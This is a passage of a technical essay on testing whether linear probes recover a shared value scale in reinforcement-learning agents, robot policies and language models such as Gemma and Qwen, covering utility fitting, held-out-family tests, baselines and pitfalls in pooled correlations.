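The families should share as few descriptive features as possible, so that the probe can't rely on a feature that merely correlates with value. Topics with different labels can still share such features. Of the 14 topics Gilg and colleagues used, one contains harmful requests and another covers security and legal matters. A probe trained without the first topic could still learn from the second to give dangerous requests low scores. A stricter test would leave both topics out of training.

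The families also need to overlap in value and to include options that the network avoids. The number of families matters more than their size. A pool of 6,000 tasks in 14 topics allows at most 14 tests of whether the probe transfers to a new family, and fewer if some topics resemble each other.

### Giving every option a value

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the natural measure of an option's value is its expected return, the total reward the agent collects on average after taking it, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth, an object worth 10 points three steps away has a return of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The agent may have learned to value the object differently, so researchers should check that its choices follow the expected returns.

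A language model collects no reward while it is in use, so researchers infer values from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This model treats the utility of an option as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, because the same network may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing x over y is

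P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a story has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.6, and a maths problem has μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the network should choose the story with probability Φ(0.8), or 79 per cent.

In practice, researchers start with the observed choices and use a computer to search for the means and deviations that make those choices most probable. The means are the fitted utilities. They also predict choices that nobody has observed. If a spreadsheet task has μ = −0.3 and σ = 0.6, the network should choose the maths problem over it 69 per cent of the time and the story over it 94 per cent. Researchers can therefore leave some choices out of the fit and count how many the utilities predict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) set a threshold of 85 per cent,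 which all 28 of its fits exceeded.

Testing every pair is impractical, since 6,000 tasks make nearly 18 million pairs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of Gilg and colleagues' work, reports about 15 comparisons per task. An algorithm from Mazeika and colleagues picked the pairs, favouring pairs of tasks with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The order of the options also has to vary. If food always came first and the network tended to pick whatever came first, every food would get too high a utility, and the error would look like a real difference between families.

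### Why the families need a joint fit

The Thurstonian formula depends only on differences between means, divided by the noise. Adding 5 to every μ, or doubling every μ and every σ, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A separate fit for each family would therefore have its own arbitrary zero and unit. Setting σ to 1 for every option does not solve this, because the unit then depends on how noisy the choices within that family are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits each subject area separately and compares outcomes only within an area, which is legitimate for its purpose. A test for a shared scale needs many choices between options from different families, and a single fit that covers all the families.

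Even mixed pairs don't fix the levels if one family always wins. If the network chooses every story over every maths problem, raising all the story utilities by another 10 fits the choices slightly better, so no finite gap is best. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the condition that rules this out in a closely related model. However we divide the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that beats some option in the other at least once. When the condition holds, the best-fitting utilities in that model are unique except for a constant added to all of them, according to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026).

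A joint fit assigns comparable utilities to options from different families even if the network has no stable way of comparing them. Researchers should therefore report the fit's accuracy on mixed pairs separately. If the utilities predict 90 per cent of choices within families but only 60 per cent of choices between them, they are a poor target for the test, and a probe's failure to match them across families would be weak evidence against a shared scale.

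### Fitting the probe

Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

the sum over training options of (w·x + b − μ)², plus α times the sum of the squared weights.

A larger α penalizes large weights more heavily. A probe with more weights than examples needs some constraint like this. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 training examples will fit those examples perfectly whether or not they contain any signal.

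The probe should read each option's activation from a prompt that contains only that option. Gilg and colleagues did this, using paired choices only to obtain the utilities. Their probe therefore could not detect a decision the network had already made between two tasks. The classifiers in the brain experiments, however, might have detected a planned button press.

With 14 families, researchers fit 14 probes, each trained without one family. They must also choose the layer and the penalty α without using the omitted family, and the best way is to hold out the training families in turn. Tuning α on new options from the training families tends to favour too small a penalty, because features peculiar to those families help the probe only on those families.

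### Scoring the predictions

Three results matter for each held-out family: the correlation between scores and values within it, the error in level and unit, and the accuracy on pairs that cross families. The level is c and the unit is m in the line score = m·v + c, where v is value. Even a good probe will have m below 1, because its scores stay closer to the average when its information is poor. If a well-calibrated probe's scores correlate at 0.8 with value on new options from the training families, m will be about 0.8² = 0.64 for those options. The held-out family's m should be compared with that figure rather than with 1.

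Researchers often pool the predictions for all the held-out families and compute a single correlation. This can hide complete failure. In the following invented case, the probe ranks the options backwards in every family:

| Held-out family | True values | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Maths problems | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Harmful requests | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

The correlation is −1 within each family but +0.8 across all nine options. The probe ranks 27 of the 36 pairs correctly, or 75 per cent. All 27 are mixed pairs, which it gets right only because the families don't overlap in value. Accuracy on mixed pairs is more informative when the two options are close in value.

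Pooling can also make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose a probe learns nothing and always predicts the average value of its training families. In the example above, it gives 3.5 to every story, 5 to every maths problem and 6.5 to every harmful request, because leaving out a good family lowers the average of the rest. The pooled correlation is −0.95. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found the same effect when they left out one example at a time from random data. A standard classifier should have scored 0.5 on their ranking measure, but averaged 0.23.

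For their main result on unseen topics, Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions from different topics before computing the correlation, so it reflects both differences between topics and ranking within each topic. Elsewhere they computed a correlation for each topic and averaged the results, which avoids this mixing.

### Baselines and random labels

The text-encoder baseline is the main check on descriptive features. Researchers train the same kind of probe on the same utilities, with the same families left out, but replace the network's activations with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model produces to summarise each option's text. The encoder has to be strong. Gilg's team first used a model with 22 million parameters. After a reader objected, they tried one with 8 billion, and its embeddings did almost as well as activations from the network before it was trained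 as an assistant.

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on utilities may find evaluative as well as descriptive information in this baseline's embeddings, since representing what people consider good is useful for modeling language. If the network's own activations beat the baseline, they contain something that the encoder lacks or makes harder to read. If they don't, the network may still have a shared scale, but the test provides little evidence of one.

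A network with the same design but random weights shows how well the probe can predict value from the input alone. A maze agent's activations encode the colours on the screen even before training, so if red objects are good in every family, a probe can predict value from the untrained network.

A probe might memorise answers instead of finding them in the activations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a difference of 26 points, which they call the probe's selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

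Memorising random labels helps a probe only if the test repeats training items. A held-out family shares no items with the training families, so a probe trained on random values should do no better than chance on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point about a test on word sequences that never occurred in training.

Random labels are still useful for measuring how high a probe can score by luck. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this by shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire procedure 200 times per layer. In a transfer test, researchers should shuffle values only within each training family. The shuffled probes can then still learn that stories have higher values on average than harmful requests, so the real probe has to outperform them by ranking options within families. But shuffling can't detect a probe that relies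 on harmfulness, because it also breaks the link between harmfulness and value.

### The ceiling set by noise

Errors in the fitted utilities limit how well any probe can score. When Gilg's team repeated their measurements, the new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the originals. If the errors in the two runs are independent, a perfect probe would correlate at √0.94, or about 0.97, with the utilities from either run. Pairwise accuracy could reach only about 87 per cent, because the utilities themselves did not reproduce every choice.

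The ceiling within a family can be far lower. A repeat correlation of 0.94 means that noise accounts for 6 per cent of the variance in the whole pool. If the true values in one family are spread a quarter as widely as in the pool, the same noise accounts for about half of that family's variance, and a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.70. Some families are also noisier than others. Gilg's team ran the same procedure on another model, which refused about 35 per cent of harmful requests, and they think these refusals distorted its utilities. A low correlation in such a family may be due more to poor measurement than to a poor probe, so each family needs its own ceiling.

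### Turning a suspected feature against value

If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular feature, they can test it on a held-out family of options in which the network's preference for that feature is reversed. For example, if the network prefers shorter tasks in every training family, the held-out family could be one in which it prefers longer tasks. A probe for shortness will rank that family backwards, which distinguishes it from a probe for value.

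High accuracy elsewhere can't substitute for this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built three test sets to expose this problem in probes for lying, and several earlier probes did much worse on them. But passing these tests doesn't rule out reliance on other correlated features. On one model, a probe with nearly perfect scores on all three sets scored 0.171 on a different test, where guessing would score 0.5.

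With a language model, researchers can also reverse an option's value without changing the option. Gilg and colleagues told the model that it hated cheese and then offered it a maths problem about cheese. The problem's wording is the same with or without this instruction, so a probe that reads only the problem's content would give it the same score in both cases.

### Probes that compare two options

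Some researchers train a probe on the difference between two activations and ask which option is better. With a linear probe, this is equivalent to scoring each option alone, because

w·(xA − xB) = w·xA − w·xB.

A linear difference probe computes w·(xA − xB), which equals w·xA − w·xB. For example, if w = (2, −1), xA = (3, 1) and xB = (1, 2), the difference between the activations is (2, −1) and its score is 5. Scored separately, A gets 5 and B gets 0, which also differ by 5. Because the probe always contains a score for each single option, it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, whereas a nonlinear probe that takes in both activations at once can.

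The two methods can still learn different weights. Anything that all the options in a family share cancels when one option is subtracted from another, so a probe trained only on pairs from the same family can't learn how high that family should rank against others.

The equivalence also requires a separate activation for each option. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts that each contained both texts. One prompt ended by naming the first text as better, and the other by naming the second. Their probe therefore scores a verdict on the pair, and could succeed even if the network had no separate value for either text.

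### How 95 per cent became 65

*Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how easily such a test can go wrong. A looped transformer is a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Kirin trained a small network to read these activations for two replies to a user and predict which reply people had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 95.2 per cent accuracy on 8,552 new pairs, but the revised figure is 64.7 per cent.

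The main cause was the order of the replies. The test always presented the preferred reply first, and the reader's score had a constant bias of about +1.26 towards whichever reply came first. If the reader favoured the wrong reply by 0.5, its score would still be +0.76, which counted as correct. In a rerun, accuracy was 94.9 per cent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 per cent with it second. Averaging each pair's score over both orders gives the figure of 64.7 per cent. When test accuracy peaked, accuracy on the training data, where the order was random, was about 31 points lower. The first version dismissed this warning sign as an artefact of the random order.

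A separate error inflated the accuracy of a linear probe on differences. Each pair of replies had supplied two rows of data, the difference between the replies and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin had divided the rows at random, so many test rows were sign-reversed copies of training rows, and a linear probe that fits one automatically gets the other right. Keeping both rows of a pair on the same side of the split removed the leak, and accuracy fell from 84.5 to 61.5 per cent. In a transfer test, the same leak could occur if two families contained versions of the same task.

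Leakage also made one score misleadingly low. A probe that had to label single replies as preferred or rejected scored 21.75 per cent, far below chance, because 74 per cent of the test replies had a partner in the training data with the opposite label. A linear difference probe was right about 84.5 per cent of pairs, but such a probe already contains a score for single replies that ranks the same share of pairs correctly. The gap between the two results is therefore not evidence that the network represents preference mainly as a relation between replies, as the first version took it to be. After the correction, Kirin had both kinds of linear probe rank the same pairs, and the difference probe's advantage on the last loop was 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero.

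A truncation error had also lowered the accuracy. The software cut off the ends of long conversations, which is the only place where the two replies differ. This left 615 of 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs, and another 34 pairs already had identical texts. The scoring counted all 649 as mistakes. Keeping the ends of the conversations and counting ties as half correct raised one linear probe's accuracy from 56.5 to 60.6 per cent. In a transfer test, the same error would lower accuracy most for the family with the longest texts, and could be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

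## What is known from reinforcement-learning agents?

Many reinforcement-learning agents have a shared value scale because their designers built one in. In an actor-critic agent, the actor, or policy, gives a probability for each action, and the critic, or value head, gives one number that predicts the total reward still to come. Training adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared difference between this prediction and the reward that follows. It also makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted. Points from food and money are added to the same total, so the critic has to score both in the same units.

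The actor and the critic often share every layer except the last. If the critic's output is a weighted sum of the activations in the final shared layer, the critic is a linear probe fitted to every family of options. A new probe fitted to that layer and tested on a held-out family would therefore mostly recover the critic. The test is informative in layers that only the policy uses, or in an agent trained without a critic.

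A critic also scores whole situations rather than single options. If a room contains food worth 3 and money worth 4, and the agent is going to take the money, the critic predicts about 4, which doesn't identify the better object. An agent could therefore have an accurate critic and still choose between objects by separate rules.

### What actors and critics store

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) uses an assembly line to show why a policy may not need to represent value. An agent accepts or rejects each part as it passes. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so an ideal actor needs just two internal states. The expected reward also depends on how many parts are left, so the critic has to track that number too.

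They then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, with the actor and critic in separate networks. They measured how much information each network's activations held about various quantities, and compared this with a single shared network. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the separate critic held 41 per cent more information about value than the shared network, and 35 per cent more about which level the agent was playing. The separate actor held 20 per cent less information about the level than the shared network, and 23 per cent more about which action links two successive observations.

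The actor also held 37 per cent more information about value than the shared network, although nothing trained it to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data the agent gathered. The critic influences how the actor's weights change, and this led the agent into situations where the screen reveals more about future reward. The actor extracted roughly the same fraction of that information as the shared network. A value probe could therefore succeed on an actor by using information visible on the screen, so it has to outperform the same probe applied to the raw image or to an untrained network.

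Separating the networks doesn't always remove the complication. Phasic Policy Gradient, another algorithm in the study, periodically trains the actor's layers to predict value through an extra output, so the actor has a built-in scale too.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plays the video game Pong at expert level with only three active neurons in the layer shared by its policy and its critic. One of these neurons barely distinguishes between actions, but its activity correlates with value at 0.52, and the paper classes it as a neuron for value and not for action. Silencing it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. The critic takes no part in choosing moves after training, so the policy must rely on this neuron too. A second neuron correlates with value just as strongly and does distinguish between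 actions, so the neurons do not divide cleanly into ones for value and ones for action.

An actor and its critic can also learn different goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic had learned to assign the highest value to touching the wall, while the actor had learned to keep moving right, even past the wall. A probe that perfectly recovered the critic's scale would therefore have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

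Something similar happens in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose policy and value heads share 15 layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles in which the middle layers favour the winning move but the final output favours another. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the value head rates the position after the winning move above the position after the policy's preferred move. Most of the winning moves are part of sacrifices, and the policy usually favours quiet moves instead. The value head needs a separate run on each resulting position, so the policy did not have access to both scores when it selected a move. Still, the network has an accurate common scale for positions, and its policy departs from that scale particularly on sacrifices.

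### No test across kinds of reward

No study of a game, maze or planning agent appears to have trained a value probe on some kinds of object or reward and tested it on another kind. Language models that learned a maze by reinforcement are a separate case, as are language-model agents in a grid game and the shopping simulation WebShop, because all of them had already learned from text what people value.

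Research on agents that play Sokoban has looked for plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a linear probe reads the activations for one square of the board and predicts whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) adds probes for the agent's path and for the box it will move next. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that negative activations travel backwards along a failing plan and erase its last steps, which lets another plan emerge. This is a form of evaluation, but only among options of one kind.

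Maze agents usually have a single goal. The agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looks for cheese, and the researchers could redirect it to other squares by editing the activations that track the cheese. Because the agent has only one kind of reward, a probe can't be trained on one kind and tested on another. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) probed for something close to value, the overall score that the chess engine Stockfish gives a position. But the training and test positions came from the same archive of games, and AlphaZero already has a value head, an output trained to predict the result of the game.

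Langosco and colleagues tested an agent on unseen objects, but without a probe. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing. This agent seems to value keys for their own sake, so its expected points would be the wrong target for training a value probe.

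Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) come closest to a test across goods in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*. They trained networks of 256 artificial neurons to choose between offers of up to five goods. An offer's value was the good's value per unit times the quantity times the probability of receiving it. The value per unit was never an input, so the networks had to learn it from rewards. In all 20 networks that learned the full set of tasks, the direction along which activity varied most tracked the value of the chosen offer, and the direction with the second-most variation tracked which offer the network chose.

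Ten of these networks learned from offers in which quantity and probability never varied together, and they then chose accurately when both varied at once. But the goods in these new offers were familiar. The network stores the learned worth of a good in the connections that carry its quantity into the network, so a new good would have no learned worth until those connections changed. Battista and colleagues suggest that the network could learn a new good without retraining the circuit that compares offers, but they did not test this with an unseen good.

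The actor and the critic were both linear readouts of the same neurons, so training directly pushed these networks to carry a single value signal. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) used an earlier design, in which a separate value network reads the decision network's activity and predicts reward from it. If the value network's errors never change the decision network's weights, this design puts less pressure on the decision network to form a common scale.

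### Robots that learned by imitation

The closest results on unseen tasks come from robot policies trained by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. These policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Their training used no reward and no critic, so any value in their activations arose without a training signal for it.

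*SAFE* (2025) trained small detectors on such models' activations to recognise when a robot is failing at its task. Each detector is measured by the chance that it gives a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Across the simulated benchmarks, one detector averaged 81.4 per cent on tasks it had trained on and 78.0 per cent on unseen tasks. The detector transferred well, but it is a small neural network, not a linear probe, and it may rely on signs of failure that look alike in every task, such as an arm that has stopped moving or an object slipping from the gripper.

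*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes on the policies' activations. The probes' target for each moment of a successful attempt was 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining, so a moment 50 steps before the end gets 0.61. Every moment of a failed attempt gets zero. On the LIBERO-Goal benchmark, the probes reached an R² of about 0.75 for new attempts at familiar tasks and 0.55 for unseen tasks. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and always predicting the average gives 0.

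| Source of the probe's input | R² on familiar tasks | R² on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general image model | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general image and text model | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Zhang, Nie and colleagues take the similar scores of very different models as a sign that the result is not peculiar to one model. But the similarity also weakens the evidence for a shared value scale. DINOv2 and CLIP, which serve the same purpose here as the text-encoder baseline, trail the robot policies by only 0.04 on unseen tasks. Most of what transfers is therefore available to any model that represents the scene well.

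Tests that change the instruction give another reason to doubt that the probe reads value. A plate that is almost in position is promising if the instruction is to push the plate, but irrelevant if the instruction is to open a drawer. The Pi0.5 probe that did best on unseen tasks read the vision encoder, which never receives the instruction, so swapping instructions did not change its score. In layers that receive the instruction, one probe scored the original instruction higher than a substitute in only 53.7 per cent of pairs, and in two other runs the original scored slightly lower on average.

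Transfer was also much worse on two other benchmarks. On CALVIN-D, the best R² fell from 0.30 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on unseen ones. On RobotWin, R² was between 0.83 and 0.87 on familiar tasks but between −0.93 and −0.78 on unseen ones, far worse than predicting the average. The rank correlations on RobotWin were only 0.11 to 0.18, so the negative R² did not come merely from a probe ranking moments correctly but using the wrong units. Zhang, Nie and colleagues do not claim robust transfer between tasks.

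Their strongest result concerns order within a task. They compared pairs of moments from the same task and timestep whose targets differed by at least 0.2, so the probe could not succeed just by learning which tasks are easy or how much time had passed. In each of ten runs, the probe ranked at least 89.58 per cent of the pairs correctly. Accuracy with shuffled labels never exceeded 51.19 per cent, but this mainly checks the scoring, because randomly swapping the labels would bring any probe to about 50 per cent. Since both moments in each pair come from the same task, the result cannot show whether the probe's scores are comparable between tasks.

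The researchers also used the probe to help choose the robot's movements. The robot then succeeded in 44.3 per cent of attempts to push a plate, compared with 33.7 per cent when it picked at random from 16 candidate movements. But the selection procedure first simulated each candidate and gave priority to any that completed the task, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the probe.

### Why a critic trained on a spatula is not a probe

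Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, come closer to testing unseen kinds of object. They trained critics on a robot's attempts to pick up either a box or a spatula, then tested them on a knife, which none of them had been trained on. Training on the spatula helped more than training on the box, presumably because a spatula and a knife need a similar grasp.

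The pattern held with more objects. In one method, the critic ranks 32 candidate movements while the policy stays fixed, so any improvement must come from the critic. The method's success rate with wine bottles rose from 24 to 44 per cent, mainly when the training set grew to include bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. This resembles the clusters we would expect if a value scale covered only some families of options.

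These critics learn a valuation, whereas a probe should read out one that the network already has. Korniak and colleagues trained a new multi-layer network that takes in Pi0.5's activations, the robot's state and a proposed movement, and learns from reward which movements succeed. Its success shows that the activations describe objects well enough for another network to learn their value, but Pi0.5 itself may not value anything. The experiment also tests transfer between grasps more than transfer between kinds of reward, because the critic never had to compare a knife with a box and every object earned the same reward for a successful lift.

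### A gridworld that could decide the matter

A fairly small experiment could fill the gap. An agent moves on a grid that holds two objects at equal distances from it. The objects are gems, fruits or bottles, and each kind comes in the same 40 patterns. A separate random draw for each kind gives the patterns values spread evenly between −4 and +4 points. Stripes may then be good on a gem and bad on a fruit, so the agent can't rely on a pattern to have the same value across kinds. The round ends when the agent touches an object and collects its points. If time runs out, the agent loses 5 points, so it has reason to take the better object even when both are bad.

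The agent trains on all three kinds, in same-kind and mixed pairs, and only the probe goes without the third kind. The network has a policy output and no critic. After each round, the training program changes the weights by an amount proportional to

(points collected − average points in recent rounds) × the change that makes the agent's actions more likely.

The program keeps the average outside the network, so the network doesn't have to predict its reward. Researchers should first check that the agent picks the better object in nearly all mixed pairs.

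The probe reads the agent's activations at the start of rounds that contain a single object. The agent has to walk to the object whether it is worth −4 or +4, so its next move doesn't depend on the value. Researchers fit the probe to gems and fruits and test it on bottles, then rotate which kinds they use for fitting and testing. They repeat this with about 20 agents, each with new random values, and probe every layer because the last layers may encode only the next move.

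With no noise, the hypotheses predict the following accuracies:

| What the network has | Bottle against bottle | Bottle against gem or fruit |
|---|---|---|
| A shared scale that the probe isolates | 100% | 100% |
| A shared scale that the probe mixes with features of gems and fruits | 100% | 92% |
| Separate heuristics | 50% | 75% |

The 92 per cent comes from the earlier toy network, where a probe trained on two families scores options from a third family at two thirds of their value. The 75 per cent could easily be mistaken for success. If the network uses separate heuristics, the probe gives every bottle a score of zero, but it still scores gems and fruits correctly, and a good gem is usually worth more than a random bottle. Accuracy on mixed pairs therefore counts as evidence only if it is above 75 per cent, or if the options are so close in value that this baseline falls towards 50.

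Two more groups of agents would help interpret the result. One group has a critic attached to the policy's last layer, where a shared scale should exist by construction. If the probe fails to transfer there, the problem is in the probe or its training data. The other group has no critic and chooses only between objects of the same kind, so separate rules for each kind would be enough. If the probe transfers in agents trained on mixed pairs but not in this group, the need to compare unlike things probably produced the scale. If it transfers equally well with and without mixed-pair training, networks may form a shared scale even when their task doesn't require one.

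## Does a probe trained on some tasks predict a language model's preferences among others?

Gilg and colleagues ran a held-out-family test on two language models, using topics as the option families. Probes trained with a topic left out predicted preferences within the whole pool almost as well as probes trained on every topic. A shared value scale would produce this result, but so might other features that requests share across topics, since every option was a written request to the same assistant.

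The models were Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections: WildChat (real messages to ChatGPT), Alpaca (everyday instructions), MATH (competition problems), BailBench (harmful requests) and STRESS-TEST (requests that set one value against another). In each trial the model received two tasks, named the one it would do, and then did it. The fitted utilities therefore summarise what the models chose to do, which may differ from the preferences they would report.

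The researchers fitted each probe on 4,000 tasks, chose the ridge penalty on another 1,000 and tested on the last 1,000. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices, so fitting chance errors in the training utilities could not raise the probe's test score. On Gemma, the probe reads the activation at the marker that closes the user's message, about halfway through the network's 62 layers.

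A separate language model sorted the tasks into 14 topics. When another model repeated the sorting, the two agreed on 88.2 per cent of the tasks they placed under labels they both used. Some mathematical tasks were probably labelled "coding" or something else, so the training data for a probe trained "without maths" may include a little maths.

### Preferences in an unseen topic

The correlations between the probes' scores and the fitted utilities were as follows:

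| Model | New tasks from familiar topics | Tasks from an unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in utility that the probe's scores account for. When the topic is new to the probe, that share falls from 75 to 70 per cent on Gemma and from 89 to 76 per cent on Qwen. Qwen's probe is more accurate, but more of its accuracy depends on having seen the topic.

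The figures for unseen topics come from pooled predictions, so they partly reflect differences in average utility between topics. If half the variation in utility lay between topics, and a well-calibrated probe got every topic's average right, a pooled correlation of 0.834 would require a correlation of only about 0.63 within topics, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63² is roughly 0.834². Predicting a new topic's average is still notable, because separate heuristics give no reason to expect it unless the new topic resembles an old one, as harmful requests resemble questions about security.

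Both probes also outperformed the baseline built on the 8-billion-parameter text encoder, and their lead widened on new topics because the baseline's performance fell more than theirs. This widening is more informative than the lead because, on a familiar topic, a probe can do well by identifying the type of task and relying on the model's preferences for similar tasks. That helps less on a new topic.

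Training the model as an assistant appears to improve the transfer. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* compared how well activations from different models predict the assistant's utilities, using 12 topics and a larger pool of tasks. On unseen topics, the correlation was 0.82 with activations from the assistant version of Gemma, 0.63 with those from the pre-trained version, which had only learned to continue text, and 0.35 with those from a small text encoder. The assistant's advantage over the pre-trained version was largest for maths, coding and topics where safety matters, which developers concentrate on when they turn a text predictor into an assistant.

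A correlation of 0.63 is high for a network that has no settled preferences about tasks. Pre-trained networks may already represent what the character they are writing would value, since this helps predict what the character says next. Or they may represent facts about tasks that correlate with the assistant's preferences, much as an animal might represent that an action leads to food without that representation being its valuation of the food. In that case, assistant training might later turn these descriptions into valuations, or it might only improve the descriptions that the probe reads.

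The comparison also has a technical weakness. The probe used the assistant's activations at a marker between turns, but the pre-trained network's activations at the last word of the prompt. Assistant training may teach a network to gather information about a request at that marker, which would help a probe predict almost anything about it. A reader of the earlier account proposed a better control, taking two assistants with different preferences and checking whether each one's activations predict its own preferences better than they predict the other's. If they did, a general ability to summarise requests could not explain the difference.

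The researchers also repeated the original procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and reached 0.915 on new tasks. Its probes did better on safety-related topics when those topics were left out of training. The model's refusals had distorted its utilities for those topics, and training on the distorted utilities probably made the probes less accurate.

### Removing the direction and training again

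A high correlation on unseen topics could come from one direction or from dozens. To find out, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations and then deleted its direction from every activation:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

where u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Every task then gets the same score from the old probe, whatever the model thinks of it. They trained a second probe on what remained, deleted its direction as well, and carried on in this way. After each deletion they measured how well a new probe predicted preferences in familiar topics, and how well it did on average when they left out each of 13 topics in turn.

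On familiar topics the correlation barely fell, even after several deletions. On unseen topics it collapsed after the first.

This result is the study's most direct evidence on whether Gemma has a shared scale or separate heuristics, because it compares two kinds of probe in the same network. The later probes fit the topics they were trained on, presumably by adding up features that go with value in particular topics, but they predict little on a new topic, as expected if the network uses separate heuristics. Only the first probe transfers well to new topics, as expected if there is a shared scale. If Gemma had only separate heuristics, the first probe would not have transferred either. If a dozen common features had each contributed a little, transfer should have declined gradually from one probe to the next.

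The measure is also cleaner than the headline figures, because it averages correlations within topics instead of pooling the predictions.

However, as Gilg and colleagues describe the procedure, the direction they deleted came from a probe trained on all the topics, including the ones they later held out. Deleting such a direction can itself damage transfer. Suppose a network has two separate rules, where a story rated v has the activation (v, 0) and a maths problem rated v has (0, v). A probe trained on both has weights (1, 1). Deleting its direction changes stories to (v/2, −v/2) and maths problems to (−v/2, v/2). A probe trained only on stories gives every maths problem the same score before the deletion and ranks them backwards after it.

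This artefact probably does not explain the collapse in Gemma. In the two-rule network, the deletion also prevents any linear probe from scoring both families correctly, whereas in Gemma new probes still predicted all the familiar topics together. But the artefact may have made the collapse look steeper. Fitting the deleted direction on the training topics alone, separately for each held-out topic, would show how much.

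Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later directions encode confounds specific to particular topics, but another of their results seems to conflict with this. They used the first three directions to score tasks while Gemma played about twenty different characters, and compared the scores with each character's own utilities. The median correlation was 0.58 for the first direction and 0.55 for the second. A direction that encoded only facts about tasks should do badly when the character's tastes change. Perhaps the second direction encodes valuations specific to some topics, in which case Gemma has both general and specific codes for value, as the brain appears to. Or perhaps most of the characters kept enough of the assistant's tastes for facts about the tasks to still predict their preferences. The third direction fits this last explanation better, since its correlation averaged about 0.50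 for characters with positive interests but only 0.16 for characters whose instructions reversed the usual preferences.

### Value, or a description that goes with it?

A direction shared by all the topics might represent something other than value, such as whether a request is harmless or easy to answer well. To separate value from these properties, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's preferences.

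*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first tested short instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". The instructions covered eight subjects, including cheese, cats, gardening, astronomy and rainy weather, with six tasks written for each subject. For every task, the researchers measured how much the instruction changed the model's probability of choosing it and how much it changed the probe's score. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about the instruction's subject, and at 0.65 across all tasks, including those the instruction did not mention.

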